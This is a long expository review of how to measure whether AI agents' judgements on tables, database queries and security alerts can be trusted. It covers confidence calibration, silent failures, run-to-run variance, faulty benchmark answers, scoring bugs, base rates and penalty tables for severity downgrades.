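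If it is, the agent can answer only the cases it is surest of and pass the rest to a person. Suppose the ten verdicts now have different confidence levels:

| Verdicts kept | Coverage | Correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 100% | 6 | 40% |
| 7 most confident | 70% | 5 | 29% |
| 4 most confident | 40% | 4 | 0% |

Avoiding all four errors requires a person to review two correct verdicts as well. If every verdict had the same confidence, the agent could only drop cases at random, and the error rate would stay at about 40%. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) describes a system for querying patient records that makes the same trade-off. The system estimates confidence from the agent's trace and uses it to refuse a question, stop a run early or withhold the final answer.

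### Confidence in answers about tables and graphs

Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, asked five models 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables and had them state their confidence in each answer. Voss also tested a method that doesn't use stated confidence. This method writes the same table in four formats (Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV), asks the question once with each, and uses the share of matching answers as the confidence.

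The last two columns below give the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5.

| Model | Stated confidence | Correct | Ranking by stated confidence | Ranking by agreement across formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 76.2% | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 69.3% | 0.54 | 0.75 |
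| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5% | 69.0% | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 65.6% | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 65.5% | 0.81 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o's last figure comes from only 500 questions. Its stated confidence was near certainty almost regardless of whether it was right. When all four formats produced the same answer, that answer was right more than 85% of the time, but when fewer than three agreed, accuracy was below 40%. On a harder set of questions, agreement across five runs of the same prompt ranked answers somewhat better than agreement across the four formats, for all three models that Voss tested both ways.

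A company can also correct the numbers afterwards, for instance by reading every "98%" as 69%. Voss tried standard corrections on Llama. They cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 31 points to under 5, but the ranking score stayed at 0.52 because they don't change which answers have higher confidence.

These are old models that read each table in the prompt. There is less evidence on agents, but it mostly agrees with these results. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), three ways of asking agents for their confidence all gave figures above the actual success rate, although the figures still helped to rank answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools that fetch evidence, such as web search, made small agents over-confident. This may not apply to database queries, which also fetch evidence but are usually less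 noisy than web searches.

In *AgenticPosesRanker* (2026), an agent used measurements from software tools to rank the ways a small molecule might fit a protein. Its high-confidence answers were right 50% of the time and its medium-confidence ones 75%, but the sample was too small to establish that its high-confidence answers are really less accurate. The agent also often named specific gaps in its evidence without lowering its overall confidence.

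Models can also be under-confident. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) asked four models to recommend products and checked whether the products existed in the shop's catalogue. Across twelve combinations of model and catalogue, average confidence stayed between 67% and 86%, while the share of real products ranged from 39% to 99%. The models were under-confident in seven of the combinations. Because their confidence varied so little, whether it was too high or too low depended mainly on the catalogue.

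For graphs, *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) had models judge whether one variable directly causes another. Agreement across prompts or models was the best overall guide to which proposed links were real, though its lead over the other measures was not statistically conclusive. Keeping only the links with high agreement raised precision but generally lowered recall. In a dependency graph, this filter could remove the link between a flawed library and a live service.

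*Double-Calibration* (2026), a paper on answering questions from knowledge graphs, separates doubt about the retrieved evidence from doubt about the reasoning. An agent might be 99% sure that the catalogue tags `libparse` as "test" but only 60% sure that the tag is current. If the downgrade requires both to be true, the agent's confidence in it should be about 0.99 × 0.6, or 59%. An agent that considers only whether it read the tag correctly will report 99%.

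### Confidence in a downgrade

No published study seems to measure agents' confidence specifically on serious findings they have rated too low. Good overall calibration doesn't show that an agent is less confident when it makes this error. Suppose an agent rates 100 flaws as low severity, each with 90% confidence, and 90 of them really are low while 10 are critical. The agent is perfectly calibrated, but it is also 90% confident in its ratings of the ten critical flaws. Its confidence would help with triage only if it were lower on those ten than on the other 90.

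The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was slightly under-confident overall, and in most conditions it was right every time, with 75% to 85% confidence. But when signs of moderate Alzheimer's-type disease came with conflicting information, it was right in only four of nine trials. Its confidence in those trials averaged 73%, and the difference between right answers (76%) and wrong ones (70%) was too small to be of much use. Nine trials are very few, but they show how a good average can hide failures on ambiguous cases. Researchers could run the same test on security findings by recording the model's confidence in each severity rating, then comparing its confidence in downgrades with its confidence in correct low ratings.

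### Failures without a caveat

An agent can also express doubt in words. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, by Chen and Arifuzzaman at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested whether agents that prepare data for analysis mention the problems in it. The paper calls a failure silent when the output comes with no caveat. For example, a file might list the members of the S&P 500 share index with all the company symbols for a date in one cell. An agent that can't read this layout may produce nothing, which somebody will notice. But if it keeps only the first symbol in each cell, it produces a normal-looking table that follows one company instead of the whole index.

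The benchmark uses ten groups of tasks with known hazards, and scores whether the data is correct separately from whether the agent reports the hazards. In the main comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 did the tasks with and without a general procedure that makes the model plan first and check its answer afterwards. The procedure contains no information about the hazards in a particular task.

| Hazards reported | Without procedure | With procedure |
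|---|---|---|
| Main measure | 74% | 90% |
| Tasks whose prompt named no hazard | 57% | 74% |
| Tasks whose prompt named a hazard | 76% | 93% |

Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silent failure is substantially a problem of elicitation. The model and its tools were the same in both conditions, so a general procedure shouldn't have helped if Haiku couldn't detect the hazards. Apparently it could detect many of them, but its usual way of working didn't prompt it to report them.

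That explains only part of the problem. Two weaker models gained nothing from the procedure. Without the procedure, Haiku almost always reported that units needed converting, but in all 18 relevant runs it failed to report that the documentation described a different file format from the one in use. The much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 also failed to report this in 18 of 19 runs.

Some of Haiku's gain may also come from formatting. In 22 of 147 runs without the procedure, the model wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer that the grading program rejected, and the procedure came with more tolerant handling of answers. Chen and Arifuzzaman could not work out how much this contributed to the rise in reported hazards. The measure also doesn't penalise needless caveats, so an agent that attached every standard warning to every table would score well.

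Planning accounted for 57% of the gain in the overall task score, while retries after the final check accounted for only 6%. This is consistent with alert investigations, where models that reviewed their own decisions often reversed correct ones.

### Identical runs with different answers

Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026), in *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, measured how much an agent's findings vary under identical conditions. They simulated a supply chain in which some producers deliver poor batches of certain products. No field records quality, so the agent has to trace deliveries from producers through a wholesaler to the shops, connect them with later drops in demand and sales, and identify the faulty pairs of producer and product.

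The score, called the Jaccard index, is the number of faulty pairs the agent names divided by the number of pairs that are named, faulty or both. If four pairs are faulty and an agent names three of them plus one that is not faulty, it scores 3 / 5 = 0.6.

Fifteen configurations (models at various levels of reasoning effort) each made five runs under each of four conditions, for 300 runs in all. The average score was 0.356. The table shows nine of the configurations. Variation is the standard deviation across the five identical runs divided by their mean, averaged over the four conditions.

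| Model and effort | Average score | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 0.875 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 0.650 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.499 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 0.460 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, extra high | 0.425 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.373 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.343 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 0.100 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | 0.003 | 0.50 |

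With five runs, the highest possible variation is 2.00, which occurs only when four of the five score zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort must therefore have failed completely in 16 of its 20 runs and averaged about 0.5 in the other four. A manager who saw only one of those four runs would greatly overestimate the agent. GPT-5.4 mini at low effort looks steadier only because the paper assigns zero variation to any condition in which every run scores zero.

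More effort helped the GPT models a lot, but Sonnet scored lower and varied more at high effort. Adding summary tables or a clearer prompt barely changed the overall average, while a weaker quality signal lowered that average from 0.41 to 0.23.

Łabędzki and colleagues combine the score and the variation into one measure:

utility = average score × exp(−2.25 × variation^0.88)

The penalty lowers the overall average from 0.356 to 0.151. Its two constants come from research on how people feel about losing money, so its size is rather arbitrary. The study also covers only one kind of business problem, and its models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. But the 0.12 for GPT-5.4 shows that an agent can be both accurate and fairly repeatable on this task.

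### Comparing verdicts on code warnings

When identical runs give different answers, the disagreement can show which answers need another look. *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques* (Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to sorting warnings from code scanners into real bugs and false alarms. Its consistency check runs a model several times on the same warning and compares the verdicts. A second method also gives the model the reasoning from each run and asks it to evaluate all of it before choosing a verdict.

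With these checks, three mid-tier reasoning models reached at least 98% recall on each of three test suites and dismissed at least 94.8% of the false alarms. The Juliet and SV-COMP results used only the consistency check, while the FormAI result used both methods. At the lowest of these rates, the models would miss about 2 bugs and leave 47 false alarms among 1,000 warnings with 100 real bugs. All of these rates were measured with the checks in place, so they don't show how much the checks added.

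The Juliet result is the weakest of the three because one model could often identify the original test cases even after Klieber and colleagues had removed the identifying details. They therefore rely mainly on FormAI, which they scored against their own unpublished judgements.

### Errors that every run shares

Voting works when different runs make different mistakes. Suppose each of five runs has a 20% chance of error. If the errors are independent, at least three runs will be wrong about 6% of the time. If all five runs make the same error on the same cases, the vote will be unanimously wrong 20% of the time.

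Five runs on `libparse` could easily all rate the flaw low, because each would look up the catalogue and find the same outdated "test" tag. Running the agent again could change its reasoning but not the tag. Writing the table in four formats wouldn't help, because all four would contain the tag. A real example is the loyalty-scheme question in SynthCorp, where Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same wrong number of Bronze members in all 12 of its runs.

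Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often repeated runs agree on a wrong answer. Fifty-three people had models answer each of their assigned questions 50 times. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. For 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for everyone who ran them. A few questions may have faulty answer keys, and some of the agreement came from a tendency to avoid option D. The 48% figure comes from an old model answering science questions, so it is weak evidence of how often table-reading agents agree on a wrong answer.

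Asking a different company's model helps only somewhat. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as their general preferences among the options would predict. The results are more encouraging for database queries, where *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) found that LLM judges from different providers made different errors. Combining the judges gave a ranking score of 0.82 and an average calibration gap of 3 points, and predicted correctness better than agreement among one model's own queries.

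A different kind of check can expose an error that the models share. Klieber and colleagues also had a model write programs that try to trigger the suspected bug. A validity check rejected every program written for a false alarm, so a program that passed was strong evidence of a real flaw. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the warning is false, because the model may not have found the right input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* describes EVIDENT, a system in which a program analyser determines which warnings to remove. EVIDENT rediscovered a vulnerability that both a language-model filter and human reviewers had missed.

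### Acting on uncertainty before the answer

*TableMind++* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses signs of uncertainty to correct an agent while it works. The agent is a small, 8-billion-parameter model trained to answer table questions by writing Python.

It first drafts 16 plans and reduces each to a sequence of operations, such as "filter, aggregate". It then retrieves the five most similar past questions, with plans that succeeded and plans that ran but gave wrong answers. Each draft gets a score:

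score = distance to the nearest failed plan − distance to the nearest successful plan

The distance is the number of operations to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose "filter, aggregate" succeeded before and "aggregate" alone failed. A draft that filters first is one operation away from the failed sequence and identical to the successful one, so it scores 1 − 0 = 1. A draft that omits the filter scores 0 − 1 = −1. The agent keeps the higher-scoring half of the drafts.

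Next, it writes code and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to each name, number and piece of quoted text. It leaves out routine syntax, which is nearly always certain and would mask low probabilities elsewhere. For example, three important items with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.50 have a geometric mean of 0.79, but including seven pieces of routine syntax at 1.0 would raise it to 0.93. If the mean is below a threshold (the paper gives both 0.8 and 0.9), the model reviews and rewrites the code before running it. Finally, the method takes a vote across the surviving runs, giving more weight to those with better plan scores and more certain code.

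These steps raised accuracy from 76.8% to 78.1% on Wikipedia tables and from 42.0% to 45.5% on financial questions. Removing the comparison with past plans lowered accuracy the most, and removing the weighted vote lowered it the least. The system was about as accurate as ordinary voting and used less computation.

The record of past failures gives the agent information that rerunning the model would not, so the agent may catch a mistake that the model makes every time. But the plans leave out column names, so an agent that picks the wrong one of two "Total Score" columns follows the same sequence of operations as one that picks the right one. The model may also assign high probability to the code that uses the wrong column. TableMind++ never uses its uncertainty to abstain. Cheng and colleagues say its confidence should match its accuracy, but they report only accuracy.

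## How the failures are measured, and how far the measures can be trusted

A gain of a point or two in accuracy, like the one TableMind++ achieved on Wikipedia tables, is meaningful only if the reference answers are right and the scoring program compares the model's answers with them correctly. Audits of popular benchmarks have found many cases of wrong reference answers or scoring errors. Albayaydh and colleagues list invalid measurement as one of six groups of problems in the literature on agents, alongside failures of planning and tool use.

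Researchers detect bad judgements in five main ways:

| Method | Errors it reveals | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reference answers | Wrong verdicts and ratings on realistic cases | Mistakes the expert shares, and right answers reached by luck |
| Planted defects | Misses, because the researchers know every defect they planted | Problems nobody thought to plant |
| Paired changes to the input | Which feature swayed the answer | Mistakes that are the same in both versions |
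| Traces read by hand | The wrong assumption behind an answer | Records the agent never opened, unless the reader knows they exist |
| LLM judges | Wrong answers in free wording, in large numbers | Mistakes in the reference answer, and anything the judge's instructions leave out |

Planting defects is the best way to count how many an agent misses, but planted defects can be easier to catch than natural ones. This was true of the planted query faults for the published ontology. Comparing the agent's answers with an expert's works better for realistic cases, but the expert can make the same mistake as the agent. The expert's draft answer to the loyalty-scheme question contained the agent's mistake, which was found only through a hidden log.

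A judge's instructions strongly affect which errors it counts. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026), the judge checks only whether a model miscopied or left out values from a table. Its prompt includes an instruction to ignore faulty reasoning, so a reply with correct values but a wrong conclusion would pass.

### Multiple choice and shared words

Multiple choice makes scoring easy, but it puts the right answer in the prompt. If a column's average is 43.2 and the options are 4, 43.2, 180 and 900 (invented figures), a rough estimate is enough to pick the right one. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, took questions from an existing benchmark and asked for open answers. The small model Qwen2.5 7B got 8% of averages and 6% of subtractions right on the largest tables. Its published multiple-choice scores were about 30 points higher for averages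 and 60 points higher for subtractions. The format may not explain the whole gap, because Wolff and Hulsebos had reworded some questions, and their prompt still included an instruction to "evaluate each option" although there were no options.

Open answers are harder to score. Text-overlap scores rate a reply by its resemblance to the reference answer. SacreBLEU counts shared sequences of words, and BERT-score uses a language model to compare the words' meanings. Here are their scores for four replies:

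| Reference answer | Reply | SacreBLEU | BERT-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,375 | Population of 1,375 (right) | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 1,375 | Population of 45,000 (wrong) | 0.0 | 0.81 |
| since 1908 | Founded in 1908, so 91 years (right) | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| since 1908 | Since 1974, so 25 years (wrong) | 1.0 | 0.82 |

On the second question, both methods give the wrong reply the higher score. Across all 350 replies, the scores of right and wrong replies overlapped too much for either method to separate them.

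Wolff and Hulsebos used the same 350 replies to test an LLM judge. A model had written each reply after seeing a single table row. The row held the true value in half the cases and a different value from the same column in the rest. People checked whether each reply was right. The judge, Qwen2.5 32B, accepted 95.8% of the right replies and rejected 99.2% of the wrong ones (the paper's text gives 98%). This is good evidence that the judge can match a value in a long reply to a short reference answer. But the test covered only lookups of a single value, and Wolff and Hulsebos went on to use the judge for averages, correlations and remarks about faulty data.

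They then altered the tables and had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, answer without running code. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after each change, and how often the reply mentioned the problem. The tables with missing values were about twice as long as the others, so their starting scores are lower.

| Change | Task | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Mentioned by Llama / Qwen |
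|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | Look-up | 50 → 47 | 29 → 43 | 57 / 60 |
| | Sum | 16 → 8 | 13 → 16 | 44 / 44 |
| | Average | 17 → 11 | 11 → 19 | 51 / 51 |
| Duplicate rows | Sum | 41 → 20 | 30 → 31 | 27 / 8 |
| | Average | 36 → 17 | 36 → 20 | 11 / 6 |
| Shuffled columns | Sum | 41 → 30 | 30 → 28 | – |
| | Average | 36 → 28 | 36 → 32 | – |

Duplicates halved Llama's scores, and neither model mentioned them often. Shuffled columns did less harm.

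Qwen's better performance with a value missing looks odd. On look-ups, the judge reasonably gave credit for refusing to answer. For sums and averages, the reference answer counts the blank as zero, so a model that sensibly leaves the blank out of an average is marked wrong. This rule for blanks differs from both RADAR's and TrustDABench's. The low starting scores are also a problem, because a model that gets 11% of averages right on clean tables has little accuracy to lose.

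### What 900 traces show

A score of 20 out of 30 doesn't reveal whether the other ten runs crashed or misread the data. To find out, Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 traces by hand: 30 runs by each of three open models on ten office tasks. In the tasks with CSV files and databases, many failures came from an unsupported assumption about what a value meant:

- Asked about the South region, agents also included Southeast, which was a separate region in the data.
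- Asked for orders above 24,734, agents compared that number with the order ID instead of the amount.
- Agents guessed that a region's code was "SW", found no matching rows and reported 0 without checking which codes existed.
- When a company wasn't in the database, agents used the figures of one with a similar name.
- Agents multiplied the order amount by a product price from an irrelevant table, though the amount was already the revenue.

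All of these queries run without an error. The last mistake caused all ten failures on one task by DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three models.

Successful runs can be fragile too. Llama 4 Maverick correctly counted a file's customers and averaged their ages in 22 of 30 runs. In 21 of those, it first made a mistake, typically assuming that the column was called `age`, and its code returned 0 without an error. The impossible average led it to look up the column's real name. If the wrong column had held plausible ages, the model would probably have reported their average.

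Reading traces can also expose a questionable reference answer. In Roig's benchmark, the correct answer for a company that isn't in the database is 0, though "no such company" seems at least as good. When the prompt included this rule and an instruction to inspect the tables first, DeepSeek's average rose from 15.9 to 26.3 out of 30. Without those additions, the number of correct answers in eight batches of 30 runs ranged from 12 to 20. Chance alone would produce about that much spread, so one batch of 30 is far too small to compare two similar models.

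Roig gives no figure for how often two readers agreed on a trace. A reader also has to know what the agent should have opened. In one case in *DAComp* (2025), an agent left out two necessary data sources and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, and a reader who didn't know about the missing sources would see nothing wrong.

Reading traces by hand is slow, and Roig did it only after models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had proved unreliable at the task. The models described plausible patterns and cited specific runs, but their claims weren't always correct. Newer models may be more reliable, as GPT-5.6 Sol was when it audited the traces in *EAIR*.

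*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that links an agent's claims to the commands, files and checks behind them. In one example, a coding agent's final message reported one passing test run, but the links led to two runs and showed which behaviour each had covered. A language model draws the links and can get them wrong, so the tool keeps the original records available. The paper has only two worked examples and doesn't measure whether reviewers catch more errors with the tool.

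### Wrong reference answers

Benchmarks for database questions usually pair each question with a reference query, and an agent's query counts as right if it returns the same result. One question in BIRD, the most widely used of these benchmarks, asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten, so an agent that correctly leaves out kindergarten can be marked wrong.

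Several groups have audited BIRD:

- Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had an AI reviewer flag suspicious examples, which database experts then judged. They also checked part of a newer benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow.
- Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, had two doctoral students review a random sample independently, and two professors settle their disagreements.
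- *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports a correction by hand that left a query alone if fixing it wouldn't change the result.
- *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the grader.

| Audit | Examples | Share judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* | BIRD development set | 10.5% |
| *MCI-SQL* | BIRD development set | about 27% |
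| Zhou and colleagues | 200 random examples from that set | 34% |
| Jin and Zhu | 100 random examples from that set | 48% |
| Jin and Zhu | BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of 498 | 52.8% |
| Jin and Zhu | 121 examples from Spider 2.0-Snow | 62.8% |

Different definitions probably explain much of the spread. Jin and Zhu count an example as faulty if the question is ambiguous or doesn't specify the form of the answer, while the GPT-5.4 grader put ambiguous questions in a separate category. Jin and Zhu's experts also saw the AI reviewer's reasons before they judged, which may have influenced their judgement in doubtful cases. Even Zhou and colleagues' two students disagreed on 14% of the examples they labelled. Many faults are in the questions and background notes. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) reports that a cleaned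 version of Mini-Dev changes 26.5% of the queries, 17.7% of the questions and 19.4% of the background notes.

BIRD's maintainers released a reviewed version in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors in Zhou and colleagues' sample. Zhou and colleagues used an automatic detector to estimate that about 37% of the new version and about 27% of Spider, an older benchmark, is faulty.

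These errors change the rankings. Jin and Zhu ran 16 agents on their 100 examples before and after correcting the errors, and the agents moved by five places on average. An agent called CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first, while another fell from second to eleventh. On two questions, the reference query had failed to remove duplicates from a count, so CHESS was marked wrong for removing them and another agent was marked right for leaving them in. With only 100 examples, though, a few answers can move an agent several places.

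Zhou and colleagues calculate that BIRD can't reliably separate its top system from the next 20. Their calculation assumes that correcting any faulty example could shift the gap between two systems by the largest possible amount, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller.

A headline figure can also exaggerate how many failures the benchmark caused. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) audited 81 failed tasks in which an agent had to build tables from raw company data. The benchmark had at least one error in 82.7% of the tasks, but it was at fault in only 33% of the 660 mismatched columns. Correcting the benchmark raised the same agent's success rate from 22.7% to 32.5%, so most of its failures were real. The audit covered only failures, so it couldn't find bad outputs that the benchmark had accepted.

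### Faulty scoring programs

Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks in which a model applies written rules to a case. One scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read a tax answer of $259,487.13 as $25,948,713 and rejected it. Fixing this raised three models' scores by more than 80 points each, although the models' answers and the reference answers stayed the same.

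Scoring errors that favour the model are harder to notice because nobody complains about them. In one office task, an agent has to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it, but the scoring program checks only the totals. Xiao and Cai wrote replies with the right totals and the wrong answer about the budget, and the program gave the replies full credit. In another benchmark, the task is to judge whether an agent broke a policy. It has 279 groups of examples with identical inputs but conflicting labels, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same input can't get them all right.

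Strict matching can reject acceptable answers. BIRD's rule, which requires identical results, accepted 54.2% of one system's answers and rejected some that gave a name instead of an ID number or 0.83 instead of 83%. The GPT-5.4 grader accepted about 73% of the answers it could judge.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that an agent's score depends on how the instructions, reference program, scoring rules and computing environment work together, so checking the reference answers alone isn't enough. Software can help with the wider check. The tool in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found 14 of the 21 faults that a benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently, so a benchmark that passes such an audit may still have serious faults.

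### Ten thousand alerts, a hundred of them real

Even with perfect reference answers, the mix of cases can make a score misleading. Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts and 1% are real. Its agent has 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, meaning that it reports 5% of the harmless alerts:

| | Real | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports it | 95 | 495 |
| Agent dismisses it | 5 | 9,405 |

Of the agent's 590 reports, 95 are correct, so its precision is 16% and about five in six reports are false. On a test with equal numbers of real and harmless alerts, the same agent would have a precision of 95%.

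Suppose 100 of 10,000 alerts are real attacks. An agent that catches 95 of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless alerts has an accuracy of 95%. A second agent catches only 50 attacks but raises a false alarm on just 1% of the harmless alerts. It gets 50 + 9,801 alerts right, for an accuracy of 98.5%. A program that dismisses every alert reaches 99%. Accuracy ranks the three in exactly the wrong order for a company that fears missed attacks, since they miss 5, 50 and 100 attacks respectively.

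A company can't see how many of its alerts are real, but it can estimate the share with the formula that Zhou and colleagues used for faulty examples:

real share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (5.9% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 1%. When real cases are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the company thought its false-alarm rate was 5.5%, it would get about 0.4%. The same half-point error would hardly change the estimate for BIRD, where more than a third of examples are faulty.

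Checking the dismissed alerts is difficult for the same reason. Only 5 of the 9,410 are real, so a random sample of 500 would contain none of them about three times in four. Planting attacks or replaying known ones is usually a more practical way to measure misses.

### Scoring a downgrade

A table of penalties can capture the downgrades that precision and recall leave out. The numbers here are invented, and a real company should base them on its own costs:

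| Expert's rating | Agent says low | Agent says medium | Agent says critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Critical | 10 | 5 | 0 |

An agent loses 10 points for rating a critical flaw as low-severity, because nobody may look at the flaw again, and 2 points for rating a low-severity flaw as critical, because that wastes an hour of an engineer's time.

An agent can be more accurate than another and still do more harm. Suppose an expert rates 80 of 100 findings low, 10 medium and 10 critical, and the penalty is 2 for each low finding rated critical and 10 for each critical finding rated low. One agent rates 10 of the low findings critical and gets the rest right, so its accuracy is 90% and its penalty is 10 × 2 = 20. Another rates 5 of the critical findings low and gets the rest right, so its accuracy is 95% but its penalty is 5 × 10 = 50.

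The result depends on both the penalties and the mix of findings. The second agent would score better if the penalty for rating a critical finding low were less than 4 points. A program that rates everything low gets a total penalty of 130, and one that rates everything critical gets 170, even though the penalty for rating a critical finding low is five times that for rating a low finding critical. A study that uses such a score should also publish the number of findings in each cell, so that readers can apply their own penalties.

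### Testing an agent on the "test" tag

To test whether its agent would wrongly downgrade flaws like the one in `libparse`, a company could collect 100 past findings that deserved a critical rating and 100 that deserved a low one. It needs both kinds because an agent that rated everything critical would score perfectly on the critical findings alone.

Each finding should appear in several versions. Shuffling the rows should not change the agent's rating. Adding a link that makes a live service depend on the library should raise the rating, even if the tag is still "test", and removing the only such link should lower it. An agent that ignores the graph would pass the shuffling check and fail the other two.

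The company should run each version about five times to see which errors recur. The repeats don't add new cases, so the company should calculate the uncertainty from 200 findings, not 1,000.

It also needs simple programs for comparison, such as one that rates everything low and one that just follows the tag. On ALERT-BENCH, a program with two fixed rules would have beaten every agent. If the tag-following program does as well here as the agent, the agent's score doesn't show whether it checks the graph, because the findings are too easy.

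Two experts should rate the findings using the records the agent had, without seeing its answers or each other's. They should be able to answer that the records are inconclusive. Someone should then recheck a sample that includes cases where the agent and the experts agreed as well as cases where they differed, because the agent and the experts may have made the same mistake.

The results should list misses, downgrades, false alarms and unusable answers separately, with the number of cases behind each. Partial credit should have its own column, because half credit can nearly double a score. If the agent states its confidence, the company should check how well that confidence matches its accuracy, both overall and on the downgrades. An agent that misses none of 100 critical findings could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 findings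 without a miss.
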